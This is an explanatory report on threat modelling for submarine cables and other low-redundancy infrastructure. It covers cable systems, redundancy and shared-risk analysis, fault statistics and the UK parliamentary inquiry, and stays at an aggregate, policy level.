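# Threat Modelling AI-Enabled Attacks on Submarine Cables and Other Low-Redundancy Global Infrastructure

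## Submarine cables, repair ships and threat models

Submarine communications cables are fibre-optic lines on the seabed that carry data between countries and continents, including bank transfers, phone calls, video, cloud computing traffic and much government communication. Cables fail about four times a week worldwide, usually by accident, and a small, ageing fleet of specialised ships repairs them. After several widely reported breaks in the Baltic Sea and around Taiwan, governments began to ask how much harm someone could do on purpose. A newer question is whether machines that act with little human direction, under the sea or inside computer networks, would make such harm easier to cause, harder to trace or quicker to repair.

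### The parts of a cable system

A modern cable is mostly packaging around a few glass fibres, each roughly as thick as a human hair. Lasers at one end fire billions of times per second down the fibres to receivers at the other. TeleGeography, a research firm that maps the world's cables, described the construction in a report on how the United States can protect its cables. Layers of metal and plastic surround the glass, and the cable is the width of a garden hose for most of the ocean crossing, often with extra steel wire near the shore. Crews lay deep-water cable directly on the ocean floor, but nearer land they often bury it one to three metres deep to protect it.

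Light weakens as it travels, so a long cable contains repeaters, sealed units that boost the signal at intervals. Power feed equipment on shore supplies them with electricity through a conductor inside the cable. The cable joins the land network at a landing station, a building on or near the coast, where submarine line terminal equipment converts traffic from the land network into light for the sea crossing, and back again. Regulators now treat this terminal equipment as a security matter in its own right. *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (Specht, 2026) describes a vote of 25 June 2026 in which the US Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, moved to require licences for operators of this equipment for the first time. The commission also moved to bar equipment from China and any other country it deems a foreign adversary.

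Staff monitor and manage the system from a network operations centre, which may be far from both ends of the cable. Brewster, Bashfield and colleagues (2026), in *Connected & protected*, want Australia to require operators to keep such a centre, or a remote facility with overall control of the network, in the country.

Some cable ships only lay cable, while others do repairs. After a fault, engineers on shore test the line to locate the damage. A ship sails there, hooks the cable, raises the two ends, splices in a new length and lowers the joined cable to the seabed. Keeping a ship on standby is expensive, so cable owners in a region commonly share ships and spare parts under a contract called a maintenance agreement. In 2025, the UK government told a parliamentary inquiry in written evidence that one of these, the Atlantic Cable Maintenance Agreement, was a not-for-profit cooperative with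 66 members.

### How many cables there are, and how much they carry

That inquiry led to *Subsea telecommunications cables* (2025), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which put the number of cables at about 570, with a further 80 planned. In *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, Burdette (2026) counted 607 systems in service and 102 planned as of September 2026.

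Burdette, an analyst at TeleGeography, attributes that increase partly to heavy investment, on major routes and to small islands, and partly to the firm's own efforts to track systems in more detail. The count excludes lines that serve only power transmission, research networks or private government use. It also counts each system once, though over half have several segments or branches. For example, 14 systems cross the Atlantic, but they make 18 crossings. The number of cables is therefore only a rough guide to the number of separate paths, because one system may offer two paths and several systems may come ashore at the same place.

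More than 1.5 million kilometres of submarine telecommunications cable were in service as of early 2026, enough to circle the equator 37 times (TeleGeography, *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*). There are far fewer power cables and gas pipelines on the seabed. *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) lists around 64 telecommunications cables, 10 electricity links and three gas links.

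Nearly all intercontinental data goes by cable, but the exact share is unknown and the published figures are informed estimates. The Joint Committee gave a range of 95 to 99%. The Internet Society's *Enhancing the Resilience of Submarine Internet Infrastructure* (2025) gives 97 to 98%, and the foreword to *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives over 99%. Mauldin's *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?* (2023) traced that last figure to TeleGeography, Mauldin's own employer, and from there to a US government statistic that satellites made up 0.37% of American international capacity. The statistic covered one country, and its newest data were from 2013, because satellite operators no longer have to report their circuits. Mauldin still judged the claim true, but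 acknowledged that a precise calculation would need satellite traffic data that do not exist.

### Who owns the cables

Private companies own and run most of this network, and TeleGeography describes direct public investment as rare. Telecom carriers traditionally built cables in consortia of everyone who wanted to use the line. In the late 1990s entrepreneurs began to build private cables and sell the capacity. Both models survive, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have become major investors. TeleGeography compares their usual arrangement to a condominium, in which the technology company is the anchor tenant and sells or swaps spare pairs of fibres to other users. Four other firms, one each from the United States, France, Japan and China, manufacture and install the great majority of cables.

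The Joint Committee reported that large content providers' share of used global capacity rose from 10% in 2012 to over 70% in 2022. Obosyan, writing for RIPE Labs in 2026, put their share at roughly 75% of international bandwidth demand and above 80% on the largest routes. These percentages measure use, not ownership. A content provider can lease fibres in a carrier's cable, and carriers hold fibres in cables that content providers built.

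The committee noted growing concern about competition and about reliance on foreign technology firms for critical infrastructure. The European Subsea Cables Association (2026), an industry body, replied in a letter that this investment generally benefits the whole cable sector, because every new system needs maintenance and so helps support the repair business. Both points can be true, but the incentives of private owners matter more for security. The committee argued that individual operators have little financial reason to prepare for a crisis that may never come, so that duty falls to governments, which own almost none of the equipment.

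### What happens to traffic after a fault

When a cable breaks, the equipment at each end loses the signal and traffic moves to other paths. Most companies that use cables spread their capacity over several of them, so if one fails, their traffic continues over the rest. Mauldin (2025), in *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs*, calls this approach "safety in numbers". The internet's routing system also redirects traffic. Routers in neighbouring networks constantly exchange lists of the destinations that each can reach. When a path disappears from the lists, the routers automatically switch to the next best one, typically within seconds or minutes.

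Cable faults are constant, but HM Government told the committee that rerouting is instant and causes no noticeable disruption. The committee agreed that internet users generally do not notice ordinary breaks.

Rerouting depends on spare capacity on the remaining paths and on contracts that give a company the right to use it. When a cable between Orkney and the Scottish mainland was damaged in July 2025, some customers had no disruption, others got their service back after a little while, and others had more extensive problems. One company delivers the broadband connection to the islands, and separate businesses sell the data packages. The committee found the same mix of private firms, commercial contracts and automated protocols at a national scale. Unlike Britain's electricity grid, which has a single operator, the data network has no central body monitoring its traffic or overall health.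 Witnesses disagreed about how much damage the system could take before rerouting stopped working properly.

### What satellites can replace

The Joint Committee wrote that satellites can typically handle only about 5% of the data capacity of submarine cables. The number comes from HM Government's evidence, which also gave capacities of up to 340 terabits per second for cables and 100 to 200 gigabits per second for satellites. The satellite figure is at most 0.06% of the cable figure. The 5% must have some other basis, which the government did not give, so it is better treated as an official rule of thumb than as a measurement.

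Satellite capacity is also growing fast. HM Government reported that the launched capacity of Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, grew from around 50 terabits per second in 2022 to over 325 in 2024. Starlink's *Network Update* reports that the network is adding more than 5 terabits per second every week, and Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026) describes a new model of satellite that can each send down 1 terabit per second.

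Demand is growing too. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, found a 23% rise in one year. That is about 420 terabits per second, compared with the roughly 260 that Starlink would add in a year at its weekly pace. Brodsky's total excludes private networks, which carry a rising share of international traffic. Starlink's total measures what its satellites can send to users worldwide, and much of that traffic returns to a ground station and continues by cable. Dividing Starlink's total by Brodsky's would therefore overstate the satellites' relative capacity.

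TeleGeography estimates that sending a unit of data by cable is 2,800 times cheaper than by satellite. Satellites can still keep emergency services, government and other priority users connected, or help a small island through an outage. Brewster and colleagues therefore recommend them to Australia as a partial back-up, provided the government decides in advance who pays and whose traffic gets priority.

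### What a threat model asks

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what general means, with what effect, and what would limit it. Malcolm and Chapsos sort threats to British seabed infrastructure by source (natural, human or external), by frequency and by intent. They also include the "grey zone" of hostile acts that fall below the threshold of war and that a state can plausibly deny, and they separate physical from cyber threats and insiders from outsiders. A good list like this helps with building a threat model, which covers the hostile threats and adds an assessment of what each actor could achieve.

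A threat model for submarine cables covers how exposed the system is, given its paths and spare capacity, and who might attack it, with what abilities and motive. It also covers uplift, the analysts' term for what autonomous systems would add to the abilities those actors already have. The remaining elements are the harm that would follow for the people and services that depend on the cables, and how fast service would recover.

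The British inquiry shows why it helps to separate the likelihood of sabotage today from its consequences in a crisis. Industry witnesses and the responsible minister mostly addressed likelihood, stressing that sabotage has been rare and that fishing and anchors do most of the damage. The minister told the committee that it was "overegging this pudding". The committee accepted that severe disruption is unlikely outside a period of heightened tension, but it was concerned with what a hostile state might do during one, and a record of peacetime accidents is weak evidence about that. The committee named Russia as the main actor able to cause severe national disruption to the UK, and judged that Russian intent could change faster than Britain could upgrade its defences. Because the two sides were mostly addressing different questions, they could both be right about the facts.

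Public analysis of these questions stays at the aggregate level because details of weak points would help an attacker. Governments and operators can share those details in confidence. The Joint Committee chose not to publish its estimates of key targets, and it sent its more sensitive assessments to the government at higher classification levels.

### Two kinds of autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human direction. In discussions of cable security, "AI-enabled" covers two very different kinds of autonomous system.

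An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is an underwater craft steered remotely or by its own software. Only the self-steering craft are fully autonomous. Repair crews re-bury mended cables with remotely operated vehicles, which have a human pilot. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps to reach a goal. It can affect cables only through the software that people use to operate, monitor and defend them.

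John Aitken, a retired Royal Navy commodore, told the Joint Committee that battery life, sensing and range currently limit undersea vehicles. None of these constrains an AI agent, which depends on access to computer systems and on how well their owners have secured them. Progress in undersea vehicles is therefore weak evidence of progress in AI agents, and vice versa.

HM Government expects better undersea vehicles to make covert tampering with cables more feasible, but also to help with surveying, monitoring and repair. It thinks AI could create new cyber security weaknesses or help attackers exploit existing ones, but could also improve the sensors that monitor cables and the protection of the data they carry.

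## What makes a network low in redundancy

The harm a cable fault does depends heavily on the network's redundancy. A network is redundant against a particular loss if the surviving paths still connect the places that need to communicate and have enough spare capacity for the traffic that moves onto them. A country's network may therefore be redundant against one broken cable but not against a storm that floods two landing stations.

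That definition doesn't include the number of cables or their total capacity, and the three imaginary countries in the table show why. Each cable can carry 10 terabits per second, and the other quantities are in the same unit.

| | One-cable country | Ten-cable country | Four-cable country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Normal traffic | 4 | 92 | 18 |
| Layout | One route | All ten land on the same short stretch of coast | Separate coasts, sea routes and power supplies |
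| Capacity left after one ordinary fault | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Capacity left after the worst single accident | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The one-cable country uses less than half its capacity, but it has no redundancy because its spare capacity is on the same cable that breaks. The ten-cable country has the most cables and the most capacity, yet it fails both conditions. One ordinary fault leaves it slightly short of capacity, which slows some services, and one bad accident on the landing coast can disconnect it. The four-cable country has less than half the ten-cable country's capacity, but it carries on normally after losing any one cable, and no single accident would damage more than one.

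A little arithmetic shows how much the layout matters. Suppose that any given cable is out of service 2% of the time, about seven days a year. The one-cable country is then offline for seven days a year. If faults on the four separate cables are unrelated, all four are out together for 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, which is about five seconds a year. Now suppose that trouble on the shared coast puts all ten cables of the ten-cable country out of service 0.5% of the time. That country is offline for nearly two days a year. With *n* cables, a probability *p* that any one is out for its own reasons, and a probability *s* that the shared cause has disabled them all, the chance of a total outage is

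$$P = s + (1 - s)\,p^{n}$$

Adding cables shrinks the second term to almost nothing but does not change *s*, so an eleventh cable on the same coast would not help.

The multiplication works only for unrelated faults. Faults are related when someone sets out to break several cables at once, so the five-second figure does not apply to deliberate damage. Separate routes still make the attacker's task harder, but nobody can estimate how much harder from accident rates.

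Resilience is broader than redundancy because it includes keeping essential services running during a failure and recovering afterwards. The one-cable country could improve its resilience without a second cable by arranging satellite links for hospitals and banks in advance. The ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) recommends such plans for small island states, some of which have only one international cable, as Tonga did when a volcanic eruption cut it off in 2022. A country with plenty of redundancy may still recover slowly if its cables fail, because it has never decided whose traffic to restore first.

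### Shared risk and chokepoints

The ten-cable country has a shared risk, a single event or place that can disable several paths that look separate. Cables may share a landing station, a power supply or a stretch of coast, and their land connections may run through the same trench. A chokepoint is a hard-to-replace place or resource that many paths depend on. A crowded landing coast can be both a shared risk and a chokepoint. The small pool of repair ships is also a chokepoint, although no data pass through it.

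The ITU cites narrow straits and shallow corridors, such as the passages at either end of the Red Sea, as examples of route concentration at sea. It warns that an earthquake, an underwater landslide or a dragged anchor in such a corridor can damage several systems at once "despite apparent cable redundancy". A country whose cables all follow one corridor can face economic consequences comparable to those of depending on a single cable.

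Engineers at one company can identify the links in its network that a single event would break together, known as a shared risk link group, and run the backup outside that group. Customers rarely have that information, so a business that buys its main line from one carrier and its backup from another may still have both lines in the same trench.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this problem "illusory resilience". Two paths are logically diverse if they have no network and no network link in common, which anyone can check from public routing data. They are physically diverse if they also use different trenches, buildings and landing areas, which an outsider usually cannot check. Sahoo and Acharya express the gap as an index. They list every physical part that either path uses, weight each part by how exposed it is to hazards, and divide the weight of the shared parts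 by the weight of all the parts:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{total weight of the parts that both paths use}}{\text{total weight of the parts that either path uses}}$$

If two paths use four equally exposed parts each and share one, there are seven parts in total and the index is one seventh, or about 0.14. The index ranges from zero for physically independent paths to one for physically identical paths. Sahoo and Acharya do not compute it for any real pair of paths, because carriers keep the full list of parts private. Customers would want to know the index, but public data provides only partial evidence of it.

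### Matching data routes to cables

Researchers have spent about a decade trying to fill in that missing list. They first used public records to map long-distance fibre routes on land, then tried to work out which submarine cables internet traffic uses. Nautilus, a 2023 mapping system, for example, starts from traceroutes, which are measurements that list the routers a packet of data passes on its way to a destination. For each link between consecutive routers, Nautilus estimates where the two routers are from eleven location databases and discards any position that would require the signal to travel faster than light. It then looks for cables with landing points near both ends and ranks them by whether the companies that run the routers also own a share of the cable.

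*Xaminer* (Ramanathan, Sankaran and Abdu Jyothi, 2024) combines this map of nearly a million links with models of natural hazards. For each hazard, it marks the cable segments with a landing station in an exposed area and counts the links they carry. About 60% of segments were exposed to earthquakes, but only 30% of links. For solar storms, the figures were about 15% of segments and about 60% of links. The share of cable segments exposed to a hazard can therefore be much higher or lower than the share of links that depend on them. The analysis also showed that landlocked countries can face high risk from cable damage. Chad, for example, reaches submarine cables through a few neighbours.

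These percentages describe exposure, not the likelihood that the cables will fail. They also count links rather than traffic, and one link may carry thousands of times as much as another. The matching of links to cables is also imperfect. In targeted tests, Nautilus ranked the expected cable first for 77% of links and lower for another 19%, and it had no match for the remaining 4%. Ramanathan and colleagues used only the top-ranked cable, so they probably assigned a good many links to the wrong one.

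To address this weakness, Sahoo and Acharya replaced the chain of inference with three simpler signs of shared risk in public data. They checked how often each sign appeared where shared risk was unlikely.

If two networks depend on the same physical line, routers might withdraw both networks' routes within the same minute when it breaks. Sahoo and Acharya tested for this shared timing by replaying routing records around five physical incidents from 2024. None of the twelve pairs of network groups that should have shown the effect did. When the timings were shifted at random, same-minute coincidences appeared in 44.4% of 24,000 trials. In real disruptions, networks lost routes in stages over many minutes, so Sahoo and Acharya rejected the test.

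Another sign was that operators used the same buildings. Sahoo and Acharya compared the lists that 47 large network operators publish of the facilities where they connect to one another. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of buildings on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.094 for operators in the same region of the world and 0.024 for operators in different regions, where the typical pair had no building in common. Both operators in 153 of the 1,081 pairs were at one campus, which means it housed 18 of the 47 operators. Operators report these lists themselves, and a shared address does not establish that a particular customer's data go through it.

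For submarine cables, the sign of low redundancy was a shared landing area. Sahoo and Acharya grouped 68 cable systems with 606 landing points into twelve intercontinental corridors and checked whether each pair of systems in a corridor had landing points within the same 25-kilometre zone. The share of pairs that did ranged from 31% to 100%, reaching 100% in two corridors. Using a radius of 10 or 50 kilometres instead changed no corridor's share by more than 20 percentage points. In a comparison group of 2,625 pairs from different corridors, 10.3% shared a zone. Of eleven pairs of cables recorded as damaged in the same event in 2024, ten shared a zone, and the other pair had landing points 357 kilometres apart.

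The result for co-damaged cables is weaker than it looks, because cables damaged together usually serve the same corridor, where a large share of all pairs meets the test anyway. A stricter check would compare the eleven pairs with pairs in the same corridors that were not damaged together. The test is also generous because a long system may land in a dozen countries, and two systems match if they share one landing area, even if they are far apart everywhere else. The radius is a working definition of a neighbourhood, and most accidents would affect a much smaller area. The study is good evidence that cables which look like alternatives often come ashore close together, but it cannot be used to estimate the chance that one event would break both.

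A failure at a shared landing area does less damage to a network if traffic has another route. Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*, tested this for links between Australian cities. They copied the published maps of six providers, which together account for about 92.5% of the market and include the national academic network. They treated each provider as a separate layer and connected the layers at internet exchange points, the sites where networks hand traffic to one another. They then worked out which links probably follow the same road, railway or domestic submarine cable, and sorted them into 51 shared risk groups. Nine of the groups affected all six providers, and 17 affected only one.

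Lang and colleagues removed every group, then every pair of groups, and checked whether all the cities in the model could still reach one another. No single failure split the whole network. Of the 1,275 double failures, 1,164 left every provider's network connected, and 96 split at least one provider's network but left a route through other providers. The remaining 15 cut some place off entirely, usually one with few alternative routes. Connections through other providers therefore prevented 96 of 111 potential disconnections, or 86%.

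That is encouraging, but the model tests only whether a path exists. It includes no traffic, so a surviving path counts as a success even if it would be too congested to use. It also leaves out the commercial agreements that decide whether one provider may send traffic over another's network, and includes some links that are only planned. But Lang and colleagues also made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that links shared a route when the maps were unclear, and removed a whole link if any part of it ran alongside another.

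These studies examine whether a separate path survives, which is the first condition for redundancy. They do not measure the second condition, spare capacity, because operators do not publish how much traffic each cable carries or how much more it could take at short notice. The disagreement over whether well-connected countries are safe is mostly about spare capacity.

### Why traffic gathers on a few cables

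Spare capacity matters more as traffic concentrates on fewer cables. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy expects a small number of new, high-capacity cables to carry a growing share of traffic, largely because technology companies are building them to supply their own services. Just two cables provide about 75% of the UK's direct transatlantic capacity. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told the committee that over the next decade the system would become "both more efficient and more fragile". Large cables are efficient because they have room for many users, but cutting a new cable removes far more capacity than cutting an old one.

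The committee cautioned that the 75% figure does not mean losing those two cables would stop three quarters of British internet use. Much traffic never leaves the country, the cables do not run at full capacity, and, judging by the figures, the UK's links to Europe could absorb what the transatlantic cables carry. However, much of the capacity between the UK and Europe is also concentrated in a few cables and landing stations, as is a large part of Europe's own transatlantic capacity.

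Cables also follow the same routes because doing so is cheaper. According to the ITU, a modern cable costs $30,000 to $50,000 per kilometre, and following an established route can save 15 to 30% of the total because landing stations, land connections and permits already exist. Elsewhere, the ITU puts the extra cost of a different route at 15 to 25%. The two ranges do not quite agree, since a 30% saving equals a 43% premium. On a $250 million cable, a premium of 15 to 25% is $38 million to $63 million, and a new landing station with its land connections can add another $15 million to $30 million.

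The owner pays that premium, while much of the benefit goes to others whose traffic survives a failure on the usual route. Lenders also steer investment toward busy routes, because they typically want buyers to have committed to 40 to 60% of a cable's capacity before construction, and buyers are easier to find there. Each new cable makes its landing hub more attractive to the next investor. The ITU estimates that more than 80% of new investment stays on established routes.

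TeleGeography points out that transatlantic cables to the United States used to land mostly in one area of the East Coast, but private investors have since spread new landings along much more of it. Large technology companies can afford to do this and need to keep their own data centres connected. However, they also concentrate traffic on fewer, larger cables.

Regulation can also cause clustering. According to TeleGeography, operators complain that slow and unpredictable permits discourage new routes, and protected marine areas can push cables into the same corridors. The European Subsea Cables Association told the Joint Committee in May 2026 that geographic diversity remains a priority in route planning, but that other seabed development leaves less and less room for it.

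### The dispute over rerouting

The industry's position is that well-connected regions already have enough diversity. TeleGeography counts 96 cables landing in the United States, up from 30 in 2000, with 34 more on the way, and argues that measures against routine accidents also protect against malicious damage. But it accepts that extra cables add little diversity when they all come ashore in the same few places.

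The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) records the industry case from British witnesses. Alasdair Wilkie, who chairs the Atlantic maintenance agreement, said that cables serving the UK need only seven to ten repairs a year, and that repairs in north-west Europe have fallen while the length of cable has grown. Mick McGovern of Alcatel Submarine Networks, which makes cables and runs repair ships, said that cables come ashore at a variety of sites, and compared rerouting data to a navigation app that sends drivers around a blocked motorway.

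The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the limit of rerouting, since a diversion helps only if the other roads have room. When a committee member asked how many cables would have to fail before rerouting stopped working properly, neither man had a formal assessment. McGovern replied that only a cable's operator would know what it carries. Wilkie's "initial reaction" was that "an awful lot" would have to go down before anyone in the UK felt a change, but he also said that the maintenance agreement covers repairing cables, not operating them. The committee therefore had an experienced person's impression but no measurement.

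The Joint Committee concluded that the government relied too much on "having lots of cables" and paid too little attention to what the network could absorb. Matthew Bowden, a marine engineering executive, had urged the committee to consider the capacity of the cables cut and the ability to reroute traffic, not just the number of cables. Published capacity figures usually give a cable's theoretical maximum, but only capacity that is already "lit", meaning that the equipment at each end is installed and working, can take diverted traffic immediately. Jeremy Steventon-Barnes, a former chief technology officer of the network company EXA Infrastructure, suggested that not all fibres have the equipment to run at their maximum. Real spare capacity is therefore lower than the published figures imply, but no public source gives the difference.

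The committee thought an immediate, complete disconnection of the UK implausible, but it worried about a tipping point at which the remaining routes have too little capacity and rerouting stops working properly. It found that the government's contingency planning did not seriously consider this possibility. Sir Chris Bryant, then the telecoms minister, answered that cutting most or all of the transatlantic cables would be "quite an ask". Kevin Adams, a senior official, defended planning only for transatlantic disruption by arguing that the UK has resilient connections to Europe, but this defence holds only if an attacker leaves those connections alone.

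The government has since moved towards the committee's view. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, the digital economy minister, said that the confidential risk assessment now extends beyond transatlantic cables and includes co-ordinated sabotage. Officials have given the technical assessment to the Treasury and the banks to help them plan, and have begun exercises on which data should get priority. Baroness Lloyd still described rerouting after the breaks the UK sees as strong "for the most part". The European Subsea Cables Association also accepts the need to prepare for unlikely but severe disruption.

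Industry's confidence is justified for ordinary faults, which happen one or two at a time and which existing networks handle every week. For a co-ordinated loss of several large cables, the public evidence supports neither confidence nor alarm. Each operator knows its own lit capacity, but no one in the UK routinely adds up the figures. The committee asked the government to collect regular updates from operators on what each cable carries, how much traffic it could take at short notice, and how well operators could prioritise critical services. Testing the second condition would require these data.

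### Other kinds of infrastructure

Published comparisons between cables and other infrastructure are few and general. Lang and colleagues took their definition of robustness from research on electric power networks, so at least the basic method of removing links and checking what still works applies to grids. The Joint Committee contrasted the data network with the grid, which has a single operator, and this should also make the grid's spare capacity easier to track. TeleGeography remarked that nobody can fully hide cables, just as nobody can fully hide grids or pipelines. None of these comparisons covers large power transformers or satellite navigation, so it is unclear whether measures of shared risk and spare capacity designed for cables would work for either.

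## What the record of cable faults shows

According to the ITU, submarine cables have 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, or three to four a week. It attributes over 80% of them to human activity at sea, mainly commercial fishing and dragged anchors. Abrasion, earthquakes, underwater landslides, storms and equipment failure cause most of the rest.

The number of cable faults each year has stayed roughly level while the network has grown. The main source for this is the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body whose members include cable owners, manufacturers and repair companies. ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* puts the length of telecommunications cable at 1 million kilometres in 2014 and about 1.7 million in 2025, with no rise in yearly faults. On those figures, the rate fell by about 40%, from 0.15–0.20 faults per thousand kilometres a year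 to 0.09–0.12.

The ICPC attributes the drop in faults per kilometre to better burial, better installation and routes that avoid risky areas. Part of the drop may also come from where new cable is laid. Most damage happens in water less than 300 metres deep, so a new ocean crossing adds thousands of kilometres that trawlers and anchors seldom reach. The rate per kilometre can therefore fall even if coastal stretches are no safer.

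Faults also cluster on certain cables. Digital Watch's *Anticipating and Mitigating Risks Along the Global Subsea Network*, a record of a session at a 2026 summit in Porto, quotes Andy Palmer-Felgate of the ICPC as saying that a handful of "problem cables" in high-risk areas use up half of the world's repair capacity each year. According to the ITU, the Asia-Pacific region accounts for over 40% of repairs, and one fishing method used in the East China Sea causes about 15% of the world's faults. The global average of four faults a week therefore does not reflect most cable owners' experience.

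### Who collects the data

No public body keeps a complete record. The owner of a broken cable learns of the fault first, then the repair company. The ICPC compiles worldwide statistics from data supplied under maintenance agreements and by repair authorities. It publishes only totals and averages, without naming cables, operators or individual repairs, and its secretariat reviews each request for the full report. One ICPC analysis, which the ITU cites, covers 3,053 repairs between 2007 and 2024, or about 170 a year, in the middle of the usual range.

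National regulators collect incident reports from companies. According to the ITU, American rules that took full effect in January 2024 require cable licensees to file a notification, an interim report and a final report on any outage above a set scope and duration. A European Union directive requires digital infrastructure companies to report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency. British operators must tell the telecoms regulator about security compromises that significantly affect a service. Each regime covers one jurisdiction and sets its own threshold, so adding the reports together would not give a world total. TeleGeography also keeps a database of faults for paying subscribers, according to Burdette's *What To Know About Submarine Cable Breaks*.

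The ITU distinguishes two reasons for anonymising the data. Removing the operator's name and the exact position protects companies from commercial and reputational harm. Removing the cable's name, so that a record lists only "North Atlantic", makes it harder for an adversary to map the weaknesses of particular systems. But the more location data the collectors remove, the harder it is to tell from the record where risk is concentrated.

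The published totals cover only telecommunications cables, since the ICPC says that no global statistics exist for power cables. They omit how much traffic each fault interrupted and how many faults occurred together. They include the physical cause of a fault when it is known, but not whether the damage was intentional. An entry for anchor damage, for example, does not include the reason the anchor was on the seabed, and the ICPC says that it has no role in investigating or confirming causes.

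The ITU wants governments and industry to agree on a voluntary, anonymous standard for reporting cable faults. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a fault. In a shunt fault, damaged insulation lets seawater reach the cable's power conductor, but the fibres may keep carrying data. Some operators would count that as a fault and others might not.

### Why the shares of causes disagree

Published figures for the causes of faults vary more than the yearly total does. ICPC's *Damage to Submarine Cables from Dragged Anchors* (February 2025) attributes about 30% of incidents to anchors. The ITU report gives 14% for 2025 in one chapter and 25% in another. *Undersea Cables, Geoeconomics, and Security in the Indo-Pacific* (Govella, *Marine Policy*, 2025) has a longer series, covering 1986 to 2023.

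| Source | Period | Fishing | Anchors | Human activity overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govella | 1986–2023 | 50.3% | 22.1% | At least 72.4% |
| ICPC, note on anchors | A typical year, as of February 2025 | Not given | About 30% | Not given |
| ITU, chapter on reporting | Not given | 40% | 25% | At least 65% |
| ITU, chapter on anchor stowage | 2025 | Not given | 14% | Not given |
| ICPC, answers to the media | As of May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70–80% |
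| ITU, summary | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 80% |

The 14% and 30% figures may both be right, because they cover different periods. The ICPC published its note in February 2025, so its estimate of around 60 anchor faults a year must come from earlier years. The ITU's 14% covers only 2025 and implies 21 to 28 anchor faults, if the total that year was in the usual range. That would be a large fall, but 2025 may have been an unusual year.

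The figures may also depend on the method of counting. In 2008, a ship off Sicily dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres and damaged six cables, which could be recorded as one incident or six faults. The ICPC note uses both words in the same sentence, and the ITU refers to "cable accidents", so it is unclear whether the two figures count the same thing.

Finally, the method of identifying causes has changed. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In 2011, an ICPC paper used these broadcasts to show that anchors did far more damage than the industry had thought. Cable owners had blamed fishing for many faults that anchors caused. A series that begins in 1986 therefore probably understates the anchors' share. Roughly a quarter is a reasonable long-run estimate of that share, but no published source explains the low figure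 for 2025.

The overall human share may vary simply because some counts include faults with no known cause and others leave them out. If 140 of 200 faults come from fishing and anchors and 30 have no known cause, fishing and anchors account for 70% of all faults but 82% of those with a known cause. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026) reports that Kent Bressie, the ICPC's legal adviser, put accidental causes at about 70%. Fishing and anchors together cause most faults in every count that covers both.

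### A sample drawn from public reports

Public reports cover few cable faults, but they give details of each case that the statistics covering most faults leave out. The most useful collection of them is in *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats. The report lists 44 cable damages that became public between February 2024 and June 2025, with the place, date, cause and impact of each and links to news stories, operators' statements and social media posts. It then sorts them into 32 groupings of related damages.

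Recorded Future reports that 31% of damages had unknown causes, 25% came from dragged anchors and 16% from earthquakes or other natural events. These percentages match the 32 groupings, not the 44 damages, since ten groupings had no known cause and eight involved anchors. When the damages are counted by cable, anchors account for 15 of the 44 (34%) and unknown causes for 12 (27%), so anchors rank first instead of unknown causes.

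The sample is small and unrepresentative. At 150 to 200 faults a year, the world would have had 225 to 300 in eighteen months, so the list includes fewer than one in five. Fishing is not listed as the cause in any of the 32 entries, although it is the leading cause in the industry's records. Trawler damage that doesn't interrupt anyone's service does not make the news. Thirteen of the 44 instances of damage were in the Baltic Sea or the waters around Taiwan, but the ICPC says that the Baltic has relatively few faults and that each one attracts more attention for that reason.

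Press coverage also changes from year to year. According to Recorded Future, the trade publisher SubTel Forum counted 15 publicised faults in 2023 and 46 in 2024. Recorded Future acknowledges that more reporting may explain part of the increase. It probably explains most of it, since the industry's yearly total number of faults stayed level.

Recorded Future's sample has no earlier period to compare with, so it gives little support to the company's judgement that the risk to cables has "very likely escalated". That judgement depends mainly on the company's reading of Russian and Chinese intentions and abilities, which readers have to assess separately.

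The list is better evidence on how serious outages happen. Six of the 32 groupings involved more than one cable, and they account for 18 of the 44 damages. The three cases that caused long and serious disruption were all among these six. One followed a missile strike on a ship, which then sank and damaged cables with its anchor. An underwater rock slide caused the second, and a dragged anchor is the suspected cause of the third. These cases show that several cables can be damaged together, but reporters are more likely to cover multiple breaks, so 18 in 44 is not a reliable estimate of their share of all faults.

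### The argument from accidents to attacks

Many people in the industry draw reassurance from the accident record. TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?* invites readers to suppose that Russia and China really have recruited fishing and cargo ships to damage cables. It replies that, for an industry used to repairing 200 faults a year, a few more are "just noise". TeleGeography's point is that such a campaign would fail as a signal. A broader version of the argument concludes that the system could absorb an attack, and it goes like this:

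1. The cable system absorbs three or four faults a week with little disruption.
2. For an operator, a deliberately broken cable poses the same problem as an accidentally broken one.
3. An attack would add only a few faults to the year's total.
4. Therefore, the system can absorb an attack.

The first premise is true of the world as a whole, though less so of places with few cables. The second is mostly true. The ICPC says that the response is largely the same whatever the cause, because traffic has to move to other cables and a ship has to make the repair. It makes an exception for conflicts that might endanger the repair ship or its crew. The third premise holds for the kind of sabotage that governments have suspected so far, but it assumes that an attacker would stop at a few cables.

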